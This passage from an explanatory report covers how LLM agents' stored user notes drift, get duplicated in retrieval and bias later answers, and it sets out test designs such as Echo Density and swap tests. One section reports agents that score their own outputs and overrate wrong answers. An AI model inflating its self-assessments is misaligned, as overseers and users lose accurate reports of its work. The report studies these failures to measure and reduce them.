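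The prompt's instruction not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them" may explain part of this. A model following it could reasonably have kept an entry that a new message made less likely but didn't contradict. Sun and colleagues say that the instruction biases the pilot towards accumulation and that only the contrast between models is informative. The pilot also used only two fictional users. The published counts include reasonable inferences as well as stereotypes and fabrications, so a profile with 125 inferred attributes doesn't necessarily contain 125 errors.

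In nine of the 12 models, the number of attributes rose in nearly a straight line. We would expect this if each new message prompted about the same number of inferences and the model kept almost all of them. If old inferences had led to more and more new ones, the growth would probably have sped up. The pilot is therefore better evidence that inferences persist than that they lead to new ones.

### Correct solutions that became faulty notes

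In a larger set of experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated rewriting damages notes even when the original information is correct (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*). They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case, and chose 19 that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. GPT-5.4 then received the correct solutions and turned them into general lessons. In one version it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, and in another it updated them after each puzzle.

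After ten rounds of puzzle-by-puzzle updates, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but in the body they report that its accuracy fell to 54% and that it failed on 46%, which matches the count of 10 out of 19.

The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the harm. A model that solves 19 puzzles once may miss some on another attempt, with or without notes. When Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, average accuracy was 55.8% with puzzle-by-puzzle updates and 70.0% with a single update, although the single update had kept accuracy at or near 100% in the original run. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

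The update schedule also mattered in other tests. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 consolidated lessons from 400 solved puzzles and then tried 50 new ones. It scored 43.2% when it had updated its notes after every puzzle, 47.8% with updates after every eight and 59.0% with updates after every 32. Mixing different kinds of task in one update also made the notes worse, because the model merged lessons that didn't belong together.

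Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update, to find out which part of the process caused the damage:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its notes | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| No notes | 38.6% |
| Consolidated after every puzzle and could rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Could only add entries, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
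| Could only add entries, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions without consolidation | 76.6% |

In this table, forbidding the model to rewrite entries in place gained only 6.8 points, although they call that the most damaging single step. Also hiding the old entries gained another 20 points. When the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles instead, hiding the old entries didn't help. Rereading may do more harm when it happens more often, but they report no measure of variation between runs for the restricted versions, and one puzzle is worth two percentage points.

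The last row is the control that keeps raw episodes (full records of past tasks). It did best here, and its accuracy did not decline as the records accumulated. Raw records also did well in a text-based household game, where GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with logs of past attempts and 57% to 75% with three consolidation methods. But on app-based tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, one consolidation method scored 74%, higher than any of the sets of logs, which scored between 59% and 70%.

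The decline also occurred with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own notes, using four models. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. The length of the text wasn't the main cause, since adding hundreds of thousands of words of unrelated puzzles to the prompt lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatically optimised prompt that told the model to treat its notes as tentative hints recovered part of the loss, raising the score from 47.9% to 66.3%.

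The experiments are good evidence that notes in user profiles can be wrong even when the input is correct. Some lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, as Robin's request for a short answer did. Besides this lost information, Zhang and colleagues found confident statements in the notes that had never been true.

The puzzle results can't supply values of *p* or *r* for a guess about a user. They measure how well an agent performs a task, and a wrong pronoun may not affect whether a spreadsheet formula works. A puzzle also has a correct answer that exposes a bad rule, while Robin's profile could be wrong for months without causing a visible failure. A precise puzzle-solving method is easy to garble when notes are rewritten, but "finance manager" may be much more likely to remain intact because it is short and fits what the model already expects.

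### Models trained on their own output

People often compare this kind of degradation with *model collapse*, which happens when developers train language models on text that earlier models produced. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarizes it, rare words and facts disappear from the model's output, which becomes less varied and converges on degenerate forms.

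Later work found that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data. *Position* (2025) distinguishes a "replace" approach, in which each new model learns only from the latest model's output, from an "accumulate" approach, in which new output joins the original data. For simple linear models, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that the error stays below a fairly small limit if data accumulate but grows without limit if each generation replaces the last. If the original data are gone, the error grows without limit even with a larger quantity of model-made data. Keeping all the data but training on a sample of fixed size also seems to stabilise the error, though this hasn't been proved.

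An agent that overwrites a profile and discards the conversations behind it resembles the "replace" approach. Keeping every old version of the profile wouldn't amount to "accumulate", since the agent wrote those versions too. The user's messages correspond to the original data, and the notes can be rebuilt from them in a later correction.

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to rewriting notes than most work on model collapse, because they retrained the same original model in each of ten generations and passed only the text from one generation to the next. One measure, how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70% of the text that was most useful to another model for tasks such as answering questions prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70% did not. Notes may also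 need a check against something outside the chain of rewrites, although the experiment measured grammar and not facts about people.

### Chains of learners

A separate theory, called *iterated learning*, explains what a chain of learners ends up believing even if none of them makes a mistake. Each learner forms a belief from data the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. Researchers developed the theory to explain how languages change as children learn them from adults.

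*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then updates this to a *posterior*, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under the hypothesis. If every learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, the chain converges on the prior, whatever the first learner believed. This happens because every learner applies the prior, while only the first sees the original data.

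The proof is short. Suppose the learners' hypotheses *h* already occur as often as the prior predicts. The data *d* that they produce will then occur as often as a learner with that prior expects, and averaging the posterior over those data gives the prior back:

Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*)

The prior is therefore the distribution that another step leaves unchanged.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, using the same two-state model with different labels. The calculation can also describe an agent's guess about a user's gender. Suppose the agent gives the user a 70% chance of being a man before it reads anything. At each step, it reads a text from the previous step, settles on a gender and writes a new text. Half of the texts don't reveal a gender. The others contain a pronoun, which is wrong 10% of the time.

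If the model picks a gender at random according to its posterior, a chain at "woman" switches to "man" 49% of the time, and a chain at "man" switches back 21% of the time. The long-run share of "man" is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.21), or 70%, the same as the prior. If the model always picks the likelier gender, it chooses "man" whenever the text contains no clue. The switching rates become 55% and 5%, and the long-run share of "man" rises to 92%. Griffiths and Kalish found that for learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis, the outcome depends on how informative and how noisy the data are. In this example, any prior between 50% and 90% gives the same 92% share. A profile field that holds only one value can exaggerate a moderate bias in the same way.

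If every text states the gender and no copy contains an error, the gender recorded first can never change. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that can't be left a "sink". An agent that copies old entries faithfully comes close to this case, so its first guess matters far more than its prior.

New messages from the user also change the outcome. Perfors and Navarro (2011) showed in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* that the chain no longer ends at the prior if learners also draw conclusions from fresh observations of the world. In their experiment, chains of 20 people learned and passed on names for squares. The final names separated large squares from small ones when the squares fell into distinct sizes, and dark from light when they fell into distinct shades. All the chains followed this pattern, though there were only two per condition.

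For Robin, this is only partly reassuring. A remark about her work at the school would move the profile closer to the truth. But if she only ever asks about payroll, new messages will move it towards the model's default guess about people who ask about payroll, so more sessions of this kind won't correct a guess that they caused.

### Where the comparison with notes holds

Language models can drift towards their prior without further training. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of 12 steps with GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction and used it in the next prompt. These lifespan predictions settled into a stable distribution after about two steps, while predictions of film earnings took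 about 11. When GPT-4 estimated how often a coin landed heads, its answers drifted towards "almost always" or "almost never", as people's do in similar experiments.

Longer texts can drift too. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of models and found that biases too small to matter in one output could grow over many steps. The effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports similar distortion in repeated translation. Less randomness and stricter prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

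The comparison with notes therefore holds in two respects. One step's output becomes the next step's input, and the same model with the same leanings interprets it each time, at least until the provider changes the model. The differences matter more when someone has to correct an error:

| | Model collapse | Iterated learning | Rewritten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next step | Training data | The previous learner's data | The old note, usually with new messages |
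| What changes | The model's weights | The learner's belief | The stored text |
| Who gets the error | Everyone who uses the model | Later learners in the chain | The user, or anyone who shares the notes |
| What happens if someone deletes the faulty text | A trained model stays as it is | The next learner relies on its prior | The agent loses the guess but may make it again |

An agent's weights (the internal numbers set by training) do not change when it rewrites a note. A wrong entry about Robin doesn't make the model more likely to call the next payroll user a finance manager, and it can't erase what the model learned in training about school secretaries. Zhu and Griffiths point out that their method avoids model collapse for the same reason. Warnings that agents will "collapse" from reading their own notes are misleading if they suggest permanent damage to the model.

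Iterated learning is a closer match, but its main result describes many chains together rather than any single chain. If the prior is 70% "man", the theory predicts that about 30% of profiles will say "woman" in the long run. It doesn't predict that every profile will end up with the default or that the agent will become surer of any one entry. An agent that copies its old notes also changes them slowly, so convergence can take longer than anyone uses the product. In the experiments with GPT-4, each prompt contained only one newly drawn piece of data, so the model had no old answer to copy.

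### The missing study of a spontaneous default

A limited search of research preprints found no study that tracks a model's default assumption about a user's gender or role across repeated sessions. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the values of *p* and *r* for such a guess are unknown.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. They followed six models through 100 turns with three memory systems. They had another model add prejudiced remarks to up to 30% of the user's questions, such as blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 turns, they asked the agent to rate fictional people who differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion, and measured how far apart the groups' average scores were on a scale of 0 to 100. The agent could read its memory during these tests but couldn't save the tests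 to it.

By turn 80, the spread with Mem0 had grown by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed almost level. Bias also increased in about 70% of the pairings between one kind of injected prejudice and a different kind of decision, which shows that stored text can influence unrelated judgments later. But the prejudice came from the user's messages, and the decisions were about other people, so the study doesn't show what happens to an agent's own guess about its user.

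A direct test would start with neutral conversations and save the profile after every session. At each rewrite, the tester would make two copies of the old profile, one with the guess and one without, and have the agent update both using the same new messages. The difference in how often the guess appears in the two updated copies estimates 1 − *p* − *r*, the influence of the old note.

To test for reinforcement, the tester would have the user contradict the guess after one session in some runs and after 20 in others, with only neutral sessions in between. If the agent dropped the guess in 60 of 100 runs after one session but in only 30 of 100 after 20, the guess would have become harder to remove even though the user had given no further evidence for it.

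## Measuring how copies of one guess crowd search results

An agent that keeps separate notes can accumulate several versions of one guess. Suppose Robin asks about overtime pay, and the agent's search returns a note containing an earlier guess, "Robin is a finance manager." The agent answers and saves a new note, "Explained overtime to Robin, who manages finances." When she later asks about payroll, the search may return both notes. This is *retrieval contamination*, in which an agent retrieves a claim, saves a paraphrase of it, and later retrieves both as if they were separate evidence.

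Similarity search makes crowding likely because a request that retrieves one version of a guess usually retrieves the others. If the system passes only the top five results to the model, four versions of the guess leave room for one other note.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says a well-designed system removes duplicates. Copies are easiest to remove when they share the same words. "Leads the team that runs payroll" is harder to recognise as a copy of "finance manager". Removing notes because they look alike can also discard real evidence, since two people may have independently told the agent the same thing.

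### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose everything Robin has said justifies a 60% chance that she is a finance manager, which is odds of 3 to 2. A search returns six copies of the guess, and the agent treats each one as independent evidence that favours it by 2 to 1. The odds double six times:

(3 / 2) × 2⁶ = 96

Odds of 96 to 1 are a probability of 99%. The correct figure is still 60%, because Robin has said nothing new.

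The multiplication would be right if the sources were independent. If six colleagues had separately described Robin's job, and each description favoured "finance manager" by 2 to 1, 99% would be justified. But some notes are only partly independent. If Robin later asks how to close the year-end accounts, the note from that session may contain a little new evidence and a copy of the old guess, and only the new evidence should change the odds.

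A note can also have more than one source. "Robin is an experienced finance manager who prefers brief answers" draws on both the payroll questions and the request she made during a phone call. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of how agents turn their histories into stored records, found that agents can combine individually plausible facts into a claim that those facts don't support. It also found that when the cited passages did not support a memory, a wider search of the earlier history found support in nearly 60% of cases. An auditor who traces notes only by their citations would therefore miss some of their real sources.

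### Echo Density

To measure crowding, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, introduced a benchmark called MEchoBench in October 2026. They group records into source families by ancestry, whatever their wording. Their main measure, Echo Density (ED), is the share of the search results that one family occupies, with more weight on higher ranks:

ED = Σ *w*_r *b*_r *s*_r / Σ *w*_r

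Here *r* is a result's rank, starting at 1, and *b*_r is 1 if the result belongs to the family and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity *s*_r measures how close the result's meaning is to that of the original claim, with negative values counted as 0. The weight *w*_r is 1 / log₂(*r* + 1), so results further down the list count for less.

In this invented example, Robin asks about payroll before and after the agent has written several notes based on its guess:

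| Rank | Weight | Results before write-back | Results after write-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Is a finance manager (guess) | Is an experienced finance manager (guess) |
| 2 | 0.631 | The payroll covers 14 people | Is a finance manager (guess) |
| 3 | 0.500 | Uses Excel | Manages finances and asked about overtime (guess) |
| 4 | 0.431 | Has a deadline on the 25th | The payroll covers 14 people |
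| 5 | 0.387 | Is new to pivot tables | Wanted a formula for her finance team (guess) |

The five weights add up to 2.949. If every version of the guess has a similarity of 1, the single copy at rank 1 gives an ED of 1.000 / 2.949, or 0.34. The copies at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 have a combined weight of 2.518, which gives an ED of 0.85. The extra copies have also pushed out three useful notes, including Robin's deadline, so the agent may have to ask her for information she has already given.

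ED doesn't show whether a claim is false. If Robin had really said she was a finance manager, four copies of her statement would also score 0.85, so a tester still has to check the claim.

### One old claim in three histories

MEchoBench tests what happens when a verified correction arrives after copies of an old claim have accumulated. For each of 190 questions from four existing test sets, Li and colleagues planted an old claim, a real answer to a different question from the same set. For example, when the question is where a woman named Caroline moved from four years ago, the correct answer is Sweden and the planted answer is "abstract art".

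Each question has three matched histories. In the first, the system stores the old claim once. In the second, it also retrieves the claim six times without writing anything. In the third, it writes a new record derived from the claim after each of the six retrievals. In all three, the system then receives the same correction, followed by 30 read-only queries and a final question.

Li and colleagues ran the histories in A-MEM, Mem0, LangMem and CoM (Chain-of-Memory). DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the final questions, and GPT-5.6 judged the answers. The table combines the first two histories because their results were identical within each framework. The ranges show results across the four frameworks.

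| Measure | Stored once or only read | Written back |
|---|---|---|
| ED of the old claim before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Search returned the correction | 100% | 69%–80% |
| Average ED over the 30 later queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Final answer repeated the old claim | 0% | 20%–23% |
| Final answer was correct | 98% | 64%–68% |

Write-back lowered accuracy by 30 to 34 percentage points, far too much to attribute to chance with 190 questions. The differences between frameworks are much less certain, because the best and worst are only eight questions apart. A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem also had the same average ED, to three decimal places, on each of the 30 later queries, so the four frameworks are not independent tests.

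In the abstract, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.5% for DeepSeek before they apply their repair method. This matches the average of the read-only and write-back results in the table, although they describe both histories as involving reinforcement or write-back. The 64% to 68% range is the better measure of the effect of write-back alone.

The finding that reading changed nothing may also reflect how few records the search had to rank. In the published examples, the search initially returned four records, with the planted claim first and three background notes below it. One copy at the top of four results gives an ED of 0.39, the starting figure. According to their own text, the background notes contain no answer to the question, so they offered no real competition to the planted claim. If these four records were the whole store, repeated reading could hardly have changed the results.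 A system that ranks frequently used notes higher might behave differently, so testers should run the read-only history on one as well.

After write-back ended, the old claim's ED stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 on all 30 read-only queries, as we would expect when the store isn't changing. This shows that crowding doesn't wear off just because the agent stops writing copies. The queries don't represent any particular length of time, so the result doesn't cover systems that let old notes expire.

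### From search results to answers

Two further measures track the old claim after the correction. The first, the Reconsolidation Resistance Index, is the average of two fractions. One is the old claim's current share of the results divided by its earlier share, capped at 1. The other is the old claim's share of the results that contain either the old claim or the correction. A score of 0 means the old claim has gone, and 1 means the correction has displaced none of it.

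In the search results, the index rose from about 0.45 in the control histories to between 0.76 and 0.79 after write-back. The control score was well above 0 even though 98% of the answers were correct, because the search could still return the old record from the store. A tester should therefore compare a score with a matched control.

The second measure, the Decision Contamination Effect, is based on two scores from 0 to 4 that the judge gives the final answer, one for how well it matches the old claim and one for how well it matches the correct answer. The measure is the first score minus the second, divided by 4, with negative results set to 0. One question was about the user's last name before a change. The correct answer was Johnson, and the planted old claim was "20". All five search results were copies of that claim, and DeepSeek answered "20", which scored the maximum of 1.

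This measure misses some of the harm. After write-back, 32% to 36% of answers were wrong, but only 20% to 23% repeated the old claim. The other errors, about 12% of all answers, would score 0 or close to it if they matched neither the old claim nor the correct answer. Very few answers were wrong in the control histories, so write-back probably caused most of these errors too. An audit that looks only for the old claim would miss these errors.

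Copies of a guess can cause errors by pushing the correction out of the search results or by outnumbering it there. With A-MEM, the correction was missing for about 20% of the questions, while about 32% of the final answers were wrong. Even if every missing correction led to an error, about 11% of the answers must have been wrong for another reason. This assumes the search results didn't change before the final question.

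In one example, about the date of a picnic, the correction ranked first, above four old records, and the old claim's ED barely changed over the 30 queries. DeepSeek still gave the old date. It answered correctly in other examples with the same mix of results, so a majority of old records doesn't always lead to the old answer. To isolate the effect of the number of old records, a tester could keep the correction at rank 1 and vary the number below it from one to four, filling the other places with neutral notes.

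The model's own knowledge can also protect an answer. When asked whether two rock bands were both from the United States, DeepSeek correctly answered "Yes" even though the search returned five copies of the irrelevant answer "MiMA". It may have known this from training. Training can't supply Robin's job or a user's former surname, so notes probably matter more for questions about users. The published breakdown fits this explanation, with an average Decision Contamination Effect of 0.60 on ten questions about things users had said and 0.08 on ten questions from another test set that required combining several facts. With so few questions, the comparison is only suggestive.

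The effect also varied between practical tasks. Without the repair method, DeepSeek repeated the old claim in 30.5% of answers about shopping and 39.5% of answers to medical questions, but never in travel planning. In one shopping task, the user wanted low-carb frozen vegetables, but copies of an old recommendation for a keto bar crowded out the current information. That recommendation may have suited an earlier request, so crowding can make even a true but outdated note harmful.

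### How closely the test resembles ordinary use

MEchoBench shows what copies do once they exist, but not how often agents create them. Li and colleagues planted the old claims and required a new record after every retrieval. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such claims arise in natural conversations. An agent that saves a note after one retrieval in ten would take much longer to fill its search results with copies.

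The copies were also unusually easy to retrieve. In the published examples, each repeated the test question in full, gave the old answer, and added a sentence such as "Retrieval-derived trace 3 repeats the historical answer for future use." A record that contains a question will almost always rank near the top when someone asks it. Natural paraphrases would probably be more scattered and would have to compete with other relevant notes.

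In another respect, the test may understate the harm, because many of the planted answers were absurd. A model can reject "7 years" as an answer to a question about a grandmother's gift without knowing the right answer. A plausible answer, such as "finance manager" for a question about Robin's job, is harder to reject. The study also had no human check of borderline judgments, although a judge is less likely to misread an answer like "7 years" than a subtle mistake about a person.

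Research on more natural records does not supply the missing frequency. *Memory Is a Derivation* examines memories that agents wrote while working, but its tests of how those memories affect later tasks do not run the full cycle of reading and writing. To estimate the risk in a particular product, a tester would run it with its own rules for saving notes and log the records it retrieved before each write. The log gives the number of new copies per retrieval, and ED shows how much those copies crowd the results for real user requests.

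Write-back can also be useful. *HiMem* (2026) presents a memory system that keeps both short notes and fuller records of past episodes. If the answer to a question is missing from the notes but present in the episodes, the system extracts the missing information, checks it for conflicts and adds it to the notes. The system performed better with this feature on. The new note fills a gap using a record of what happened, whereas the notes in MEchoBench repeat a claim that the store already contains.

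### Agents that follow their past outputs

An agent can also imitate the text it retrieves. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store each task with its output, then retrieve similar past tasks as examples. They found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the new output usually resembled the old one, which they call *experience-following*. This is useful if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error, store the result, and retrieve it as an example for the next task.

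They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records. It started with 100 stored examples, retrieved four for each task and completed 2,392 tasks.
- AgentDriver predicts a car's path. It started with 180 examples, retrieved one each time and completed 2,000 tasks.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of network attack. It started with 100 examples, retrieved three each time and completed 1,200 tasks.

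Part of the evidence for experience-following is a correlation between running averages of input similarity and output similarity. Running averages change smoothly, so two of them can move together even when input and output similarity are less closely linked on individual tasks. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, even if the agent copies nothing. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by altering the stored experience and checking whether the agents' decisions changed. They tested four agent frameworks, 10 models and nine environments, and found that the agents did not always rely on the experience they were given.

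A second experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives more direct evidence that errors spread. They compared AgentDriver with a version that retrieved the same examples but was given the correct path in place of its own earlier output. The version with correct paths did better at first under every storage rule. The gap widened over the run when the agent stored all its outputs, but narrowed when it stored only those close to the correct path. In that case, the agent ended up doing slightly better than the version with correct paths. The input tasks were the same, so the difference must come from the stored outputs.

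### Choosing what to add and delete

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully. All three agents did worse when storing every output than when adding nothing, although the difference for network attacks was only a quarter of a percentage point. A strict check compared each output with the known correct answer, while a looser one used a language model's judgment.

| Memory rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
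|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the initial examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Added every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Added outputs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Added outputs that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict check, and deleted records with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict check, and also deleted rarely used records | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

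Xiong and colleagues judged each record by the later tasks in which the agent had used it as an example. They deleted a record after several uses if those tasks had gone badly on average, which removed some records that looked relevant but were unhelpful examples. When they also deleted rarely used records, EHRAgent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248, and the agent still did better than with no deletion.

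The benefit of deletion depended on how good the judge was. When a language model decided both what to add and what to delete, removing records with poor results lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. With both kinds of deletion, scores were on average 17 points higher than when storing everything if the strict check was used, but only about 4 points higher if the model judged.

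Deleting rarely used notes or notes with poor results wouldn't reliably remove a guess about Robin. Copies of "finance manager" come up whenever she asks about payroll, so deleting rarely used notes would spare them, but it might remove a true note about the school play, which comes up once a year. Deleting notes with poor results wouldn't help much either, because the payroll formula works whether or not she manages finances. The revised version of the study, by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), suggests using evaluations of later tasks as free quality labels for stored memories. Robin's wrong job title could then be labeled a good memory every time a formula worked.

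A more basic problem with the strict check is that an agent has no answer key for facts about its user. Xiong and colleagues used the known answers to stand in for a human reviewer, but an agent would have to rely on a model's judgment, often its own. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that score their own outputs and store the scores with them. The agents overrated their wrong answers, and the most overrated answers tended to have the most influence on later tasks.

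In the analysis, a record's influence is the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent trusts it. Suppose a store has 90 correct records with a score of 1 and 10 wrong ones with a score of 0, and the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to *e* raised to twice its score. The wrong records then make up 1.5% of retrievals. If the agent mistakenly gives them a score of 0.8, their share rises to 6.9%. A search that ignores scores avoids this increase, but an agent that sees a high score beside a wrong answer may still trust that answer more.

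Inflated scores did only modest harm in the test on database queries. An agent that graded its own memories got 54.0% right, slightly better than the 52.4% for an agent without memory, while one with a correction for inflated scores got 56.9%. Using a stronger grader, or one from a different family of models, did not reliably fix the scores, because its mistakes resembled the agent's. The DAIQ audit found that many models share the same defaults, so if a second model checked Robin's notes and agreed that she is a finance manager, its agreement might be little better than another copy of the guess.

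## Testing whether a stored assumption changes the agent's behaviour

Even if notes calling Robin a "finance manager" fill the search results, the agent may give Robin the same answers as it would without them, because it ignores the notes or would have assumed the same thing anyway. In a *swap test*, the tester measures the effect directly by changing one stored attribute, keeping everything else fixed and comparing the agent's behaviour under each version.

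### Running the test

To test the "he" in Robin's profile, the tester makes three copies of the agent's memory. The first keeps "he", the second replaces it with "she" and the third mentions no gender. The tester gives the agent the same request with each copy. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the tester also repeats the request with the first copy to see how often answers differ by chance. The test shows an effect only if the changed copies produce more differences than that.

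Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used this approach at OpenAI to study the user names that ChatGPT stores. They replayed only the first message of real chats as if the user had a different name, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. One request was for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on the name. This difference disappeared when the request said "some" instead of "5", so one request in one wording is weak evidence that a stored name does or does not change the replies.

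The copy without the attribute matters because having any profile can change the answers. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding about fictional people. The models took it with no user profile, with the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user, and with the profile of a user facing hardship. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the advantaged profile and 77.4% with the disadvantaged one. Comparing only the two profiles would have shown a gap of 2.7 points and missed the drop of more than 10 points that occurred with either profile.

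If the agent answers the same way with "he" in the note as with no gender, but differently with "she", the model may be assuming a man by default, as many models did in DAIQ. The note could then look harmless, and deleting it would change little.

Deleting an entry also shortens the text, so the tester should replace it with a neutral entry of similar length. Even unrelated text can affect answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared personal advice given with and without earlier context. Memory profiles based on two weeks of real use made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the user, while GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user.

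The tester should swap the attribute in the memory store, because pasting it into the prompt bypasses the search, which might fail to find it. If the agent keeps separate notes, the tester has to change every note derived from the same source, or the search may return "she" from one note and "he" from another. The agent also must not save the test conversations, since they could affect later runs.

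### Choosing the requests

A swap test needs some requests where the attribute should make no difference and some where it should. For Robin's gender, the first group could include a payroll formula and advice on asking for a raise. The second could include a short biography in the third person. If the biography's pronouns don't change after the swap, the note probably isn't reaching the model or the model isn't using it. In that case, a lack of differences in the payroll answers would be little evidence of what happens when the agent does use the note.

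Other people should check the first group, because a tester can easily overlook a reason why an attribute matters. Fang and colleagues had nine annotators review the 42 scenarios in their emotional test and removed nine scenarios that at least a fifth of the annotators had flagged. A later study, *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), kept only the 422 questions that all three of its annotators accepted.

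*DRIFTLENS* labelled each step of a model's written reasoning with a type of value, such as preventing harm, and compared the sequences of labels with and without text about the user. It also checked that this measure responded to the right things. Meaningless additions, such as extra punctuation, caused no significant change, while major life events, such as a bereavement, increased the measured difference by 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for Qwen3-4B. Attributes such as age and disability also changed the reasoning of all four models tested, although the final answers often remained plausible. A tester who reads only the answers could miss such a change, but it doesn't necessarily affect the user.

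Open-ended requests are more likely to reveal an effect. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs for random English requests, but in more than 2% of pairs when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. At a rate of 0.1%, 40 requests would have about a 4% chance of producing at least one case.

### An example with 40 requests

The tester has to decide what counts as a material difference before running the test. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades such comparisons. The grader ignores wording, tone, length and level of detail, and judges only how far the substance differs. It doesn't try to guess the cause, because the design of the experiment identifies it. These rules suit a test of a stored assumption about gender, but they would miss the effect of one like "likes short answers", which changes length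 and detail.

Suppose a tester sends Robin's agent 40 requests where gender shouldn't matter and gets these results:

| Comparison | Materially different answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "He" profile, run twice | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| "He" profile against "she" profile | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |

The excess is 22.5 − 7.5, or 15 percentage points. About three of the nine differences might have occurred without the swap, and the tester can't tell which ones without more runs.

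The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same requests appear in both rows. If none do, nine requests differed only after the swap and three differed only between identical runs. If the swap had no effect, each of these 12 would be equally likely to fall in either row, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the excess runs from −1 to 31 points. If the three requests that differed between identical runs are all among the nine that differed after the swap, the split is 6 to 0, which would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The tester therefore needs to keep the results for each request, not just the totals.

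The number of requests needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given excess, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

*N** = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *δ* is the true excess and *σ*² is the variance of the difference between the two comparisons across requests. For an excess of 15 points, this gives about 97 requests if the rows don't overlap and 45 if they overlap completely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the actual number of requests by the number needed. Here the ratio is 0.41 or 0.89, and anything below 1 means the test is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. It doesn't mean there is no effect. Forty requests are enough to justify a larger test, but not to estimate the size of the effect or to declare the agent unaffected.

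Running each request several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. A model that judges the answers adds variation too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the judge's variation alone made three or four of nine neighbouring pairs in one ranking indistinguishable. The same judge should therefore assess both comparisons without knowing which is which.

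The excess shows that answers changed, but not that they favoured anyone. To test whether the differences followed a stereotype, Eloundou and colleagues took the rate of differences that fitted it and subtracted the rate of those that went against it. If the agent gave the more technical answer to "he" in five of the nine cases and to "she" in four, there would be little sign that it consistently favoured either.

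### How prejudice in memory affects later decisions

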